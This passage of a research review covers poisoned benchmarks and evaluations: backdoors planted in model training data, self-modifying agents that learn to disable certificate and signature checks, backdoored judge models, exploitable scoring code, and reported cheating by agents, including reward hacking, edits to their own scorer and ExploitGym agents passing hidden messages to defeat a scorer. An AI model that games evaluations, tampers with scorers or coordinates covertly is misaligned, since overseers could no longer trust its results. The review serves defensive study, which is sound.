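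Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B once for each combination of task and scenario, giving 30 results. They tested the backdoor on 500 new triggered inputs for MMLU and 300 for each of the other tasks. The benchmark score rose in all 30 cases, and the attack success rate ranged from 82.33 to 100 percent.

| What the attacker poisoned | What the developer trained on | Benchmark gain, in points | Attack success rate |
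|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | The training set | 2.28 to 37.26 | 91.67 to 100% |
| Test set | The test items | 19.44 to 53.24 | 87.33 to 100% |
| Test set | Rewritten test items | 19.16 to 42.76 | 94.33 to 100% |
| Test set | Rewritten test items, after filtering | 17.48 to 42.12 | 90.33 to 100% |
| Training set, with a shared cue in both sets | The training set | 14.76 to 46.76 | 82.33 to 100% |

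The largest gains are weak evidence of ability. Qwen's MMLU score rose from 58.70 to 98.98 percent when it trained directly on the test items, because it had already seen the questions. Only 5 percent of those items were poisoned, so learning the attacker's answers could have contributed at most 5 of the 40 points. The poisoned answers also lowered Qwen's score without any fine-tuning, from 61.32 percent on the original questions to 58.70 percent on the poisoned version.

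The results with an unmodified test set are more informative. On MMLU, training on the poisoned set raised Qwen's score by 2.28 points and Gemma's by 3.60, with attack success rates of 95.80 and 100 percent respectively. These gains are modest, but they might persuade a developer to keep the dataset.

Wu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate for Qwen2.5-3B. With an unmodified test set, adding more poisoned examples reduced the benchmark gain on every task, so an attacker would want to use as few as possible. On TweetEval, 100 poisoned examples out of 10,000 were enough for an attack success rate of at least 99 percent. When the poisoned examples came from the test set, the attack success rate stayed below 8 percent even with twice as many. Those examples were repeats or rewrites of a smaller number of posts, and Wu and colleagues suggest that they covered too narrow a range for the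 backdoor to work on new posts.

Rewriting the test items sometimes strengthened the attack. On MMLU with 1 percent poison, the attack success rate was 56.20 percent after training on the original items and more than 92 percent after training on rewritten ones. This is probably because the model saw each poisoned question in four wordings instead of seeing the same wording four times, which would make the trigger easier to separate from the rest of the question.

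### Why some triggers survive rewriting

Whether a backdoor survives rewriting depends largely on its trigger. Wu and colleagues compared four triggers on MMLU: the style of the option labels, AI as a subject, rare words and invisible characters. When the model trained directly on the test items, all four had success rates between 86.40 and 99.20 percent.

They then had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrite the items. With or without filtering, the option labels survived in every item and the AI subject in at least 99.58 percent. The rare words never survived, and the invisible characters survived in only one test, in 0.80 percent of the items. Models trained on the rewritten items had attack success rates of at least 99.40 percent for the option labels and the AI subject.

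A model that rewrites a question without changing its meaning can drop a stray word or an invisible character, but it has to keep the subject. The labels don't affect the meaning either, but they are part of the multiple-choice layout, which all three models kept. A developer could remove the label trigger by converting every question to one standard format, but this would not affect a trigger based on subject matter.

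The similarity filter did not help much either. It compares the wording of a rewritten item with the original, so it misses a thorough rewrite, which can still carry the trigger and the attacker's answer. The poisoned items also did not look strange, and two common poison filters missed nearly all of them.

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found a similar pattern. Rewriting removed the signal from unnatural strings but preserved about two-thirds of the false or slanted claims that an attacker had inserted. The AI subject in BenchDoor survived much more often, perhaps because a summary can easily omit a particular claim while keeping the general topic.

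Poison is much less likely to spread when a developer asks a poisoned model for new data instead of rewriting poisoned items. *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs* (2025) found poisoned content in fewer than 0.1 percent of the synthetic examples from such models, even at poisoning rates up to 40 percent. The attacker cannot choose the developer's prompts, and ordinary prompts seldom contain the trigger. In BenchDoor, the developer rewrites items that already contain the trigger.

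### Would a developer use the data?

Wu and colleagues did not test whether real developers would adopt the data, but there is some evidence that benchmark scores can determine which data developers choose. The developers of Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), compared four mixtures of midtraining data and chose the only one that improved every benchmark. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a supplier's reputation, the price and company policy may also matter, and a careful developer might reject an unknown supplier's data even if it raised the score.

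A more serious problem is that the gains on MMLU and TweetEval were measured against M_base, which had no further fine-tuning. On an unmodified test set, Qwen's TweetEval score rose from 56.48 to 73.84, but clean examples of the same kind would probably have raised it more, since the gain shrank as the poisoning rate increased. The experiment therefore shows that poisoned data can be better than no extra data, but not whether it can be better than clean data.

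The FalseReject comparison was stricter because M_base trained on the same total number of examples. But those examples were all general instruction data, so the gain shows only that examples written for the task help more than general ones. Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment, which replaced 500 examples, is closer to what BenchDoor would need because both models trained on equal amounts of similar data.

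A developer with access to a clean dataset for the same task would have little reason to choose the poisoned one, which limits who could carry out the attack. The attacker would do best as the only convenient source, for example by publishing the official training split or selling data for a benchmark that nobody else covers.

Each configuration had only one training run, so it is unknown how much the results would vary with a different random start. With 5,000 MMLU questions, the standard error of the difference between two scores is about one percentage point or less, so Qwen's gain of 2.28 points is probably not due only to which questions were selected. A second training run might still have produced a noticeably smaller gain. The attack success rates are so high in so many configurations that they are unlikely to all be flukes.

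The models are also small, so the study provides no direct evidence about systems many times their size. Other research gives little reason to expect size alone to protect those systems. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) argues that attackers need a nearly constant number of poisoned examples, which would mean that a larger training set does little to dilute the poison. *PoisonForge* (2026), which tests poisoning at a rate of 1 percent on 12 fine-tuned models, cites work by Bowen and colleagues in which larger models were more vulnerable.

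The training method made a large difference. Wu and colleagues also trained Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B with DPO, running each model once and poisoning 10 percent of the preference pairs. In each poisoned pair, the preferred response was negative about AI and the rejected one gave similar information without the negativity. The attack success rate on new prompts rose from 1 percent to 30 percent for Pythia, but only to 7 percent for Qwen. Benchmark scores rose by 1.0 points for Pythia and 18.3 points for Qwen.

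Both models had learned the poisoned preference almost perfectly. The share of poisoned pairs in which Pythia gave the attacker's preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one rose from 6.5 percent before training to 98.7 percent afterwards. For Qwen, it rose from 1.3 to 99.6 percent. Wu and colleagues suggest that this had little effect on what the models wrote because DPO changes how likely two responses are relative to each other. For example, the probability of the attacker's response might rise from one in a million to four in a million, while that of the rejected response falls from two in a million to one. The attacker's response is then four times as likely as the rejected one, but the model will almost always write something else.

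## Poisoned benchmarks that guide self-modifying agents

BenchDoor plants a backdoor by changing a model's weights. A poisoned benchmark can also bias a system whose weights never change, if someone uses the scores to decide which version of the system to keep.

### Selection by score

Developers often call the software around an AI agent's model the scaffold. It includes the agent's standing instructions, its tools and the code that connects them to the model. A self-modifying agent improves itself by editing this scaffold. It attempts the tasks in a benchmark, examines its failures, rewrites part of its code or instructions, and takes the benchmark again. If the new version scores well, the system builds further versions on it. The changes that raised the score stay in the scaffold, so the agent carries them into later work.

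*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that starts with one programming agent and creates a new version in each of 80 rounds. An agent's chance of becoming the parent of the next version rises roughly with its score and falls with the number of versions already built on it. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20 to 50 percent, although the underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, stayed the same. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) cites a similar gain for the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), from 17 to 53 percent on part of the same benchmark. Zhang and colleagues state that their key assumption is that an agent with a higher score is better at programming and therefore better at improving itself.

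A poisoned benchmark can exploit this assumption. Suppose an agent passes three of five tests and writes four new versions of itself. Three of them make sensible changes but still pass only three tests. The fourth skips a safety check that was causing the two failures, and passes all five. The system will probably build on the fourth version, and its descendants will then skip the check too.

The same thing can happen without a self-modifying agent, whenever a developer chooses a checkpoint, a learning rate or a prompt by its score, as the Olmo 3 team did with its learning rates. The developer can only pick from existing candidates, so a bad behaviour has to appear in one of them first. A self-modifying agent is more exposed because it writes its new candidates in response to the tests it failed.

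A model that rewrites its own prompt is a simple case of a self-modifying agent. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 answer requests and rewrite its own standing instructions based on how the answers scored. They optimized the instructions on harmful requests for 50 rounds and tested them on 300 others. When a reward model scored the answers for helpfulness, GPT-4.1 harmfully complied with 7 percent of test requests at the start and no more than 5 percent afterward. When they replaced these scores with a measure of harmfulness but still told the optimizer to aim for helpfulness, harmful compliance reached 54 percent in the worst round. The study reports one result for each condition, and a developer who stopped at a different round might have gotten a less harmful prompt.

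### Thompson's compiler

Roesner and Kohno based their attack on an old argument about compilers, the programs that translate source code into a form a computer can run. Many compilers are written in the language they translate, so each version translates the next.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) describes how to hide a backdoor by adding two pieces of code to a compiler. The first recognises the login program and makes it accept a secret password. The second recognises the compiler's own source code and adds both pieces to the new compiler. After compiling this altered compiler once, an attacker can delete both pieces from the source. The compiled version will put them back whenever someone uses it to build a new compiler, so a person could read every line of the source code and find nothing wrong.

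Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He had taken the idea from an Air Force critique of the Multics operating system, but could no longer find the critique. According to *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), Karger and Schell published the first description of the problem in 1974, after examining Multics for weaknesses.

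Like the compiler, a self-modifying programming agent produces its own successor as well as other people's software. But the attacker in Roesner and Kohno's study has much less access than Thompson had, and can publish a benchmark but not alter the agent, its scaffold or its model. The attack is also less certain to work, because it depends on what the agent learns from the benchmark.

### A test that only insecure code can pass

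A program that connects to a website over HTTPS, the encrypted form of web traffic, normally first checks the site's certificate, which is evidence of the site's identity. If the program skips this check, an impostor can intercept the connection and read or change the data.

Programmers can have legitimate reasons to skip the certificate check. They often test their work on a private server with a self-signed certificate, which no outside authority has confirmed. The check would reject that server, so they turn the check off for the test.

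Roesner and Kohno built a benchmark of five short programming tasks that involved fetching data over HTTPS. In the poisoned version, every test server had a self-signed certificate, so a program could pass only by turning off certificate verification. The clean version was identical except that the servers had trusted certificates. The tests contained no instruction to write insecure code, and the task descriptions didn't mention self-signed certificates.

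The benchmark was tried on three published systems that improve themselves in different ways. The Darwin Gödel Machine mainly gives itself new tools. SICA edits the instructions for the part of the system that writes code. Hyperagents, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, has one agent that performs tasks and another that rewrites its instructions.

### From a local fix to a general habit

The agents first wrote secure code for at least some of the poisoned tasks, and it failed. The error messages pointed to the certificates, so the agents diagnosed the problem correctly, and turning off certificate checking was a reasonable fix for those servers.

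The harm came when the agents turned the fix into a rule for future work. In one SICA run, the agent wrote itself an instruction to turn off the check so that it could handle self-signed certificates. Later, on a task with a public website that had a valid certificate, it turned off the check and gave self-signed certificates as the reason. In another run, SICA with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model in late 2025, wrote a more careful instruction to provide a way to turn off the check "when needed", but then turned it off in every solution.

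Every task in the benchmark required the agents to turn off the check, so a broad rule for doing so scored at least as well as a narrow one. The descriptions also contained few clues for recognising the exceptional case. SICA's committee of judge models reviews proposed changes, but it did not block these instructions.

### Results on ordinary tasks

Roesner and Kohno tested whether the habit carried over by giving each evolved agent ten new tasks that involved ordinary public websites with valid certificates. Each agent solved every task three times, and the table shows how many of its 30 solutions turned off the certificate check.

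| System | Model | After the poisoned benchmark | After the clean benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 30 in both runs | Not reported |
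| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 in one run | Not reported |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 in both runs | 0 of 30 in both runs |

SICA ran for four generations and Hyperagents for five. In the runs that had a clean run for comparison, the harmful instruction appeared within the first three generations. The clean runs make it unlikely that the models would have written this insecure code without the poisoned benchmarks.

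The results for the Darwin Gödel Machine should be read more cautiously, because the attack worked only after the researchers changed the agent's prompt. The original prompt told the agent to improve its general programming ability and avoid fixes for particular problems. In early trials with that prompt, the agent never produced a tool that wrote insecure code. The researchers then edited the prompt to encourage tools that produce reusable code, but the attacker in their scenario could not edit the prompt. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what had protected the original system than of how to attack it.

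Even with the altered prompt, two of the three models resisted. In one run, gpt-oss-120b created a tool that turned off the check by default, but it wrote safe code directly without using the tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made one tool that searched for the right certificates and another that left the check on unless asked to turn it off.

The ten new tasks were fairly similar to the benchmark, so Roesner and Kohno also tried five in which the connection was only a small part of the job, such as installing a software package or looking up a city's coordinates. Across the seven agents that had learned the habit, 101 of 105 solutions turned off the check when the description mentioned HTTPS, and 92 of 105 did when only the web address showed that HTTPS was used. The original agents never turned off the check in these tasks.

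### Other security flaws

The researchers repeated the experiment with JSON Web Tokens, signed pieces of data that websites often use to recognise logged-in users. Software that does not check the signature will accept a forged token. The poisoned tests supplied the wrong key for checking the signatures, so a program could read the tokens only by skipping the check.

The researchers evolved one agent in each system, again using the altered prompt and Qwen3.5-397B for the Darwin Gödel Machine. They then gave each agent 16 new tasks, three times each. The Darwin Gödel Machine agent skipped the check in 43 of its 48 solutions, the SICA agent in 15 and the Hyperagents agent in 35. None of the original agents had skipped it.

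The agent from the Darwin Gödel Machine had built a tool that kept the signature check when the task used words such as "verify". A reviewer who tested it only on obvious security tasks could have missed the flaw. In separate tests where the task names suggested security, all three agents checked the signatures. Whether they would turn off certificate checks was less predictable, and one Hyperagents agent did so even in a task called "secure_fetch".

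A third benchmark encouraged agents to load configuration files unsafely. The Darwin Gödel Machine learned to do this in all 30 solutions. SICA and Hyperagents mostly avoided the most dangerous method, but SICA used an inadequate safeguard in 9 of 30 solutions and Hyperagents in 23 of 30.

A deliberately planted backdoor was much harder to pass on. Roesner and Kohno wrote tasks whose reference solutions contained a hidden command that returned every record in a database. When the tests did not require the command, no agent learned to add it to unrelated programs. When the tests required it, only one of the two runs of the Darwin Gödel Machine with Qwen3.5-397B produced an agent that added it to unrelated programs, in 12 of 30 solutions. The other agents tended to treat the command as a peculiarity of the programs they were working on.

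### Why the habit persists

A developer who discovers that a benchmark is poisoned might stop using it and let the agent keep evolving on better tests. Roesner and Kohno tried this with one contaminated agent from each system. The Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA used Qwen3.5-397B, and Hyperagents used Claude Sonnet 4.5. This table shows how many of 30 solutions still turned off the certificate check after several more generations.

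| Benchmark used for further evolution | Darwin Gödel Machine | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same poisoned benchmark | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Its clean version | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security benchmark with a certificate task added | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| A benchmark built to penalise this flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean version did not remove the habit of skipping certificate checks because the habit did not lower the score there. A program that never checks certificates can still connect to a server with a valid one, so it passes the same tests as a secure program. Selection by score removes a behaviour only if the behaviour lowers the score. Otherwise, it disappears only if the agent happens to drop it while rewriting itself for some other reason.

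The security benchmark, CWEval, was little better at detecting this flaw, even though the researchers had added a task to test for it. That task did not mention HTTPS, and the program received the web address only when it ran. The agent therefore lacked the cue that normally triggered the habit, and it wrote safe code about half the time. The SICA agent got a perfect score on the benchmark but still wrote vulnerable code in all 30 ordinary solutions, so a developer who relied on the score would have thought the agent was safe.

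Only the last benchmark had a large effect. It used the same style and cues as the poisoned tasks, but insecure solutions failed. Hyperagents then deleted the harmful instruction, which was the only complete recovery. SICA rewrote its instruction to keep the check on unless a task explicitly involved self-signed certificates. All 30 of its solutions were safe, but part of the original instruction remained. The Darwin Gödel Machine created a second, safe tool without removing the old one, which it still used in 8 of 30 solutions.

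To build such a benchmark, a developer must already know which behaviour the attacker planted and what triggers it, and might then find it easier to delete the instruction by hand. The agents in these experiments kept a harmful instruction, in readable text or code, because nothing in the tests favoured removing it. They did not restore anything that someone had removed, unlike Thompson's compiler, which put its backdoor back even when the source code was clean.

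### What helped the attack and what blocked it

A flaw becomes a habit only if the agent writes it while solving the benchmark, proposes a tool or instruction that includes it, carries out the proposal, and then uses the result on other tasks. Roesner and Kohno measured some of these steps separately for five kinds of flaw, using the altered Darwin Gödel Machine with gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.5-397B.

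gpt-oss-120b included turning off certificate checks in 11 of 40 proposals, and Qwen3.5-397B did so in 10 of 40. When a proposal included it, the agent carried it out in 19 of 24 attempts with gpt-oss-120b and 22 of 24 with Qwen3.5-397B. A flaw that let attackers run their own code through a spreadsheet formula appeared in only one of gpt-oss-120b's 40 proposals and two of Qwen3.5-397B's. The models had used the dangerous method to solve the tasks, but they usually specified a safe version when proposing a reusable tool.

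Several features of the certificate benchmark probably helped. Turning off the check takes only a few lines of standard code, whereas a custom backdoor is unlike anything the model would normally write. The change also has no visible effect on an ordinary website. Most importantly, the models usually leave the check on, so they failed some of the poisoned tests at first and had something to fix. A poisoned benchmark adds little if a model already writes the flaw on clean tasks, as gpt-oss-120b did with missing access controls in 6 of 10 attempts.

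The system's design also mattered. SICA and Hyperagents gave their agents broad instructions to improve and did not discourage fixes for specific benchmark tasks. The original Darwin Gödel Machine discouraged such fixes, but for reasons unrelated to security. None of the three systems' instructions for self-improvement mentioned security.

A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, resisted the attack in the Darwin Gödel Machine but not in SICA or Hyperagents. These comparisons don't show which part of a system made the difference, because the systems differ in many ways and did not all run on the same models. In early trials, Claude Sonnet 4.5 also passed the benchmark's tests by using hidden tests and reference solutions it found in the history of the benchmark's files, until the researchers fixed the leak.

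The small number of runs is a more serious limitation. The 30 solutions in each result all come from one evolved agent, so they measure how reliably that agent misbehaves, not how often a poisoned benchmark would produce such an agent. Hyperagents learned the certificate habit in two runs out of two. If the attack worked only 22 percent of the time, both runs would still succeed about one time in 20. The researchers also chose the certificate benchmark after trying several other flaws, so its success rate is weak evidence of how well a randomly chosen flaw would work.

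### Would a few poisoned tasks be enough?

Every task in the poisoned benchmark required the flaw, a poisoning rate of 100 percent. An attacker would attract less attention by adding a few such tasks to a large, respected benchmark. Roesner and Kohno leave open whether this would work.

Dilution may weaken the attack. Five poisoned tasks in a benchmark of 500 account for only one percentage point of the score. Random variation between runs can easily exceed that, so selection would often fail to favour a version that passed them. A harmful rule that applied broadly might also make the agent fail some of the other 495 tasks.

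But the final score is only one influence on a self-modifying agent. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the agent reads the logs of its own attempts and proposes an improvement based on them, so one striking failure could lead to a new rule even if it barely affects the total score. Zhang and colleagues also try each new version on just 10 tasks before testing it on more, and a single poisoned task would make up a tenth of that first set.

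Experiments on related systems suggest that a minority of poisoned tasks can be enough to compromise an agent. In *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that turn their experience of completed tasks into written skills for later use. They added 20 poisoned tasks to 40 or 50 clean ones, so 29 to 33 percent of the tasks were poisoned. Using the model Kimi K2.5, they tested four systems on three benchmarks, with three runs for each combination. The attack success rate averaged 79.6 percent and ranged from 59.3 to 100 percent. In two further settings, the rate generally rose as they increased the number of poisoned tasks from 1 to 40. However, the poisoned tasks explicitly told the agent what to do when it saw the trigger, which is a much stronger hint than a test that fails without explanation.

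In Zhao and colleagues' work on prompts, diluting the poisoned requests with others weakened the attack but did not stop it. In this version, the attacker could not change the real scores but added false ratings to harmful requests. Harmful compliance rose by as much as 23 percentage points during the 50 rounds when all the requests were poisoned, and by as much as 10 points when 10 percent were poisoned and most of the rest were harmless.

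*EVOMAL* (2026) tested the lowest poisoning rate, with eight malicious skills making up 3.4 percent of an agent's library. Six models copied the malicious content into new skills on 20.3 to 41.8 percent of 153 programming tasks, 18.3 to 32.0 percentage points more than in a comparison without the malicious content. The malicious skills were already in the agents' library, whereas an agent working through a large benchmark would first have to infer a rule from a few odd test failures. If it did so even once, and the rule did not hurt its performance on the remaining tasks, further rounds on the same benchmark would give it little reason to drop the rule.

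## Corrupted judges and scoring code

In Roesner and Kohno's experiments, the tasks caused the harm and the scoring code worked as intended. But a corrupt scorer can produce a false pass even when every task and reference answer is sound, as the bank's judge model did.

### A judge model that favours one competitor

In *BADJUDGE*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in judge models so that they would score the attacker's own model highly, whatever the quality of its responses. The attacker trains that model to include a trigger in every response, and poisons the judge's training data so that the judge learns to associate the trigger with the highest score.

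In the main experiment, the researchers trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 as a judge to rate responses from 1 to 5. The attacker's model was based on Llama-3 8B. The researchers poisoned 10 percent of the judge's training data and tested the judge on responses to 80 prompts. They say the main results are averages over three random seeds, but they list only one in their training settings.

The study compares three levels of access. Someone who publishes web pages hoping a developer will collect them can choose the text, but not its scores or which pages enter the training data. A dishonest annotator can choose the text and the scores, but not which examples the developer uses. Someone who offers a finished judge for download controls its weights (the numbers it learned in training) and can choose which examples to alter. The table shows the average score of the attacker's model before and after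 poisoning the judge.

| Attacker's access | Trigger: a rare word | Trigger: a writing style | Trigger: a sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 1.31 to 2.33 | 1.55 to 1.24 | 1.39 to 1.34 |
| Annotation | 1.35 to 2.96 | 2.38 to 4.62 | 1.38 to 1.70 |
| The judge's weights | 1.51 to 4.90 | 1.77 to 4.00 | 1.77 to 4.71 |

When the attacker controlled the judge's weights and used a rare word as the trigger, the judge gave the top score to 93.75 percent of the responses. GPT-4o-mini, which nobody had tampered with, gave the model being judged an average score of 1.61.

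The web attacker did badly because they could add the trigger only to text that already deserved a 5. The judge could learn to predict those scores from the quality of the text, so it had little to learn from the trigger. The attacker who controlled the weights altered only examples with lower scores and raised them to 5, so only the trigger could explain the new score.

Web poisoning raised scores by 20 percent, or one point on the five-point scale, only when the trigger was the rare word, though the paper's summary gives that figure for web poisoning in general. With the other two triggers the average score fell slightly, and even with the rare word the judge gave only 1.25 percent of responses a 5. These results are weak evidence that anyone could corrupt a judge by publishing web pages. The annotator's results also varied by trigger, with 10, 25 or 85 percent of responses getting the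 top score.

The attack in which the attacker controls the judge's weights also worked on two other small judges. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat gave the attacker's model the top score 90 percent of the time, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct did so 78.75 percent of the time. When a Mistral judge chose between two responses instead of rating one, the rare-word trigger raised the attacker's win rate against a Gemma model from 22.5 to 95 percent, but the other two triggers lowered it. All these judges date from 2023 or 2024, and the study doesn't test the much larger models that developers often use as judges today.

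Tong and colleagues also report that poisoning 1 percent of the data is enough to triple the attacker's score when the attacker controls the weights, but the paper gives two sets of figures for this result. In the main text, the average score rises from 1.4 to 4.6, and the judge gives the top score 81.2 percent of the time. In the detailed results, the average slightly more than doubles, from 2.03 to 4.54, and the judge gives the top score 76.3 percent of the time. The effect is large in both, but the detailed results also show that the judge's agreement with GPT-4o-mini on ordinary responses fell from 45 to 22.5 percent, so the tampering was not well hidden.

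### Why normal accuracy can hide the fault

The researchers hid the fault much better in a toxicity filter, a judge model that decides whether a prompt is safe to answer. They poisoned 10 percent of the training data for a one-billion-parameter Llama filter. This raised the share of unsafe prompts with the trigger that the filter labelled as safe by about 38 points, from 45.03 to 82.87 percent. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts barely changed, from 92.72 to 92.74 percent. The paper's summary gives 89 percent for the poisoned filter, but none of the detailed results match that number, and they support 82.87 percent instead.

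A developer who compared the two filters on an ordinary test set would see no difference. People usually check a judge by comparing its verdicts with those of human graders or a trusted model, and the responses they use are unlikely to contain the trigger. Including the attacker's model in the check would not help much. If 50 models each supply 20 responses and the judge gets all 20 of the attacker's wrong, its overall agreement falls by at most two percentage points.

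The poisoning was not hidden as reliably in the other judges. The Mistral judge that rated responses agreed with GPT-4o-mini on only 42.5 percent of them before any poisoning. Afterwards, its agreement ranged from 23.8 to 55 percent across the nine settings shown above. With only 80 responses, chance can easily shift agreement by five points, but probably not by 18. For the judge that chose between two responses, agreement fell from 78.75 to 53.8 percent when the rare-word attack succeeded. A developer with an earlier, clean version of that judge would probably have noticed the drop, but one who had just downloaded the judge would have had no clean version for comparison. Averaging the weights of two judges removed the backdoor in some settings.

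### Scoring code that an agent can reach

Benchmarks for agents usually score them with code instead of a judge. Agents can run commands and edit files while they work, so they may be able to access the scoring code or the results it reads.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents BenchJack, an auditing system that looks for such openings. It directs a coding agent to study how a benchmark computes its scores, list the weaknesses, and try to score as highly as possible without doing any of the tasks. The agent must run the benchmark in the official way and can use only the information and actions available to a model taking the test.

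Wang and colleagues used BenchJack to audit ten benchmarks that together contain more than 8,600 tasks. It got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, it cheated on fewer than 90 percent of the tasks, partly because they are so varied. BenchJack reported 219 separate flaws, which the researchers sort into eight classes.

| Weakness | Benchmarks where it was a main flaw |
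|---|---|
| The agent and the scorer share an environment | SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, SkillsBench, Terminal-Bench |
| The agent can find the answers | MLE-Bench, WebArena |
| The scorer runs code or data that the agent supplies | NetArena, AgentBench |
| A judge model follows instructions hidden in a response | None |
| The scorer accepts a loose text match | WebArena |
| The scoring rules leave gaps | MLE-Bench |
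| The scorer trusts results that the agent can change | SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro, FrontierSWE, OSWorld |
| The agent has more permissions than it needs | None |

Most of the flaws affect either one task or the entire benchmark, so one flaw in shared scoring code can matter more than dozens of bad questions. OpenAI's engineers had reviewed many SWE-bench Verified problems one at a time, but this kind of review can easily miss a weakness in how the benchmark collects test results.

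The researchers then had a second coding agent repair the benchmarks. The original method of cheating almost stopped working, but BenchJack found new ones when it searched again. After one round of repairs, the share of tasks on which it could cheat had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Three rounds brought that share below 10 percent on all four, and to zero on OSWorld and WebArena, though a different attacker might still find a way to cheat on those two. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly vulnerable after a repair, and the researchers conclude that designs like these need a scorer isolated from the agent.

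Nobody has suggested that the makers of these benchmarks left the openings on purpose, but a deliberate opening could pass for an accident as easily as an altered task could.

### How often models cheat

A loophole in the scorer corrupts a real result only if a model uses it. Wang and colleagues mention IQuest-Coder-V1, whose developers claimed a score of 81.4 percent on SWE-bench. The model had copied about a quarter of its correct answers from the official fixes in the projects' version history.

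The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), searched the records of its past tests for similar behaviour. Hamin and Edelman published the findings in late 2025 in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. They divide cheating into solution contamination, where the model finds information that gives away the answer, and grader gaming, a form of reward hacking aimed at the scoring system.

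On Cybench, a set of security challenges, models looked up answers and walkthroughs online, and at least 0.3 percent of the logs contained a success that depended on doing so. On SWE-bench Verified, at least 0.1 percent of the logs contained a success that depended on solution contamination, and at least 0.2 percent contained one that depended on grader gaming. The highest figure was 4.8 percent, on CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, where a model is supposed to break into a server through a particular vulnerability. Some models crashed the server instead, and the scorer counted that as a success. If each log counts equally, this added at least 4.8 points to the average success rate. A difference of that size can reverse the ranking of two similar models, to the disadvantage of the one that follows the instructions.

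CAISI used language models to search the logs because there were too many for people to read. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* explains that the first model reviewers were deliberately oversensitive and that staff then corrected their results by hand. The reviewers were more reliable when given the intended solution to each task. CAISI has since taken its coding tests offline and rewritten some of its instructions. It had never told models not to look up answers to Cybench challenges, so some of what it counts as cheating broke no stated rule. It counts these cases anyway because they make the score misleading, whether or not the cheating was intentional.

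Cheating can be far more common when a task can't be passed honestly. NIST's *Background* to the findings describes research from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic that used impossible versions of common benchmarks. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. CAISI's low rates therefore apply only to its own tasks and the models it had tested by 2025.

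### When the agent can edit the scorer

Agents that do machine-learning work can often edit the whole project, including the file that calculates their score. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested agents in this situation by having them improve a model that predicted credit risk, classified images or judged whether a sentence was positive. The instructions asked for a better score and did not mention changing the evaluation. The agents ran on TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) or Qwen1.5-7B, with 240 runs for each combination of language model and security setting.

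The agents tried to alter the evaluation in 50 percent of the runs. When nothing protected the scoring code, they succeeded in all of those runs, and the reported scores were often well above the true ones. When the researchers calculated the score with a clean copy of the code that the agents couldn't reach, none of the attempts affected the result. Runs with this protection took roughly 25 to 31 percent longer.

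The 50 percent figure is hard to interpret. It combines equal numbers of two agent designs and is the same for both models, so one design may have edited the scoring file every time and the other never. Atinafu and Cohen also count any change to that file as an attempt, which could include clumsy edits by models that are weak by today's standards. The lock's success is partly built into the experiment, because the locked calculation ignores the agent's edits.

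They also scripted two attacks, one that altered the scorer and one that read the test data during training. Locking the scorer stopped the scorer attack, but the test-data attack still worked in all 120 runs with each model. Blocking access to the test data had the opposite result. Using both protections together stopped both attacks.

When the agent made no changes, the reported score still differed from the trusted one in 7 of 120 runs for TinyLlama and 4 of 120 for Qwen. A developer who finds a mismatch therefore needs other evidence, such as a changed file, before calling it tampering.

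### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, went much further in trying to defeat a scorer. The benchmark gives each agent a program with a known vulnerability. To pass, the agent must exploit it to retrieve a flag, a piece of data that proves it broke in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company had reduced the models' usual safeguards for the test and meant to keep the agents off the internet.

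METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 95 percent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets can't be broken in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat and discovered they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents eventually exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there.

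Within hours, the agents had worked out how the benchmark generates its flags, so they could produce the right flag for any task. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that the scorer would also check the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained without solving the task. OpenAI had not implemented that check, so an agent could have passed an impossible task by submitting the flag it already had.

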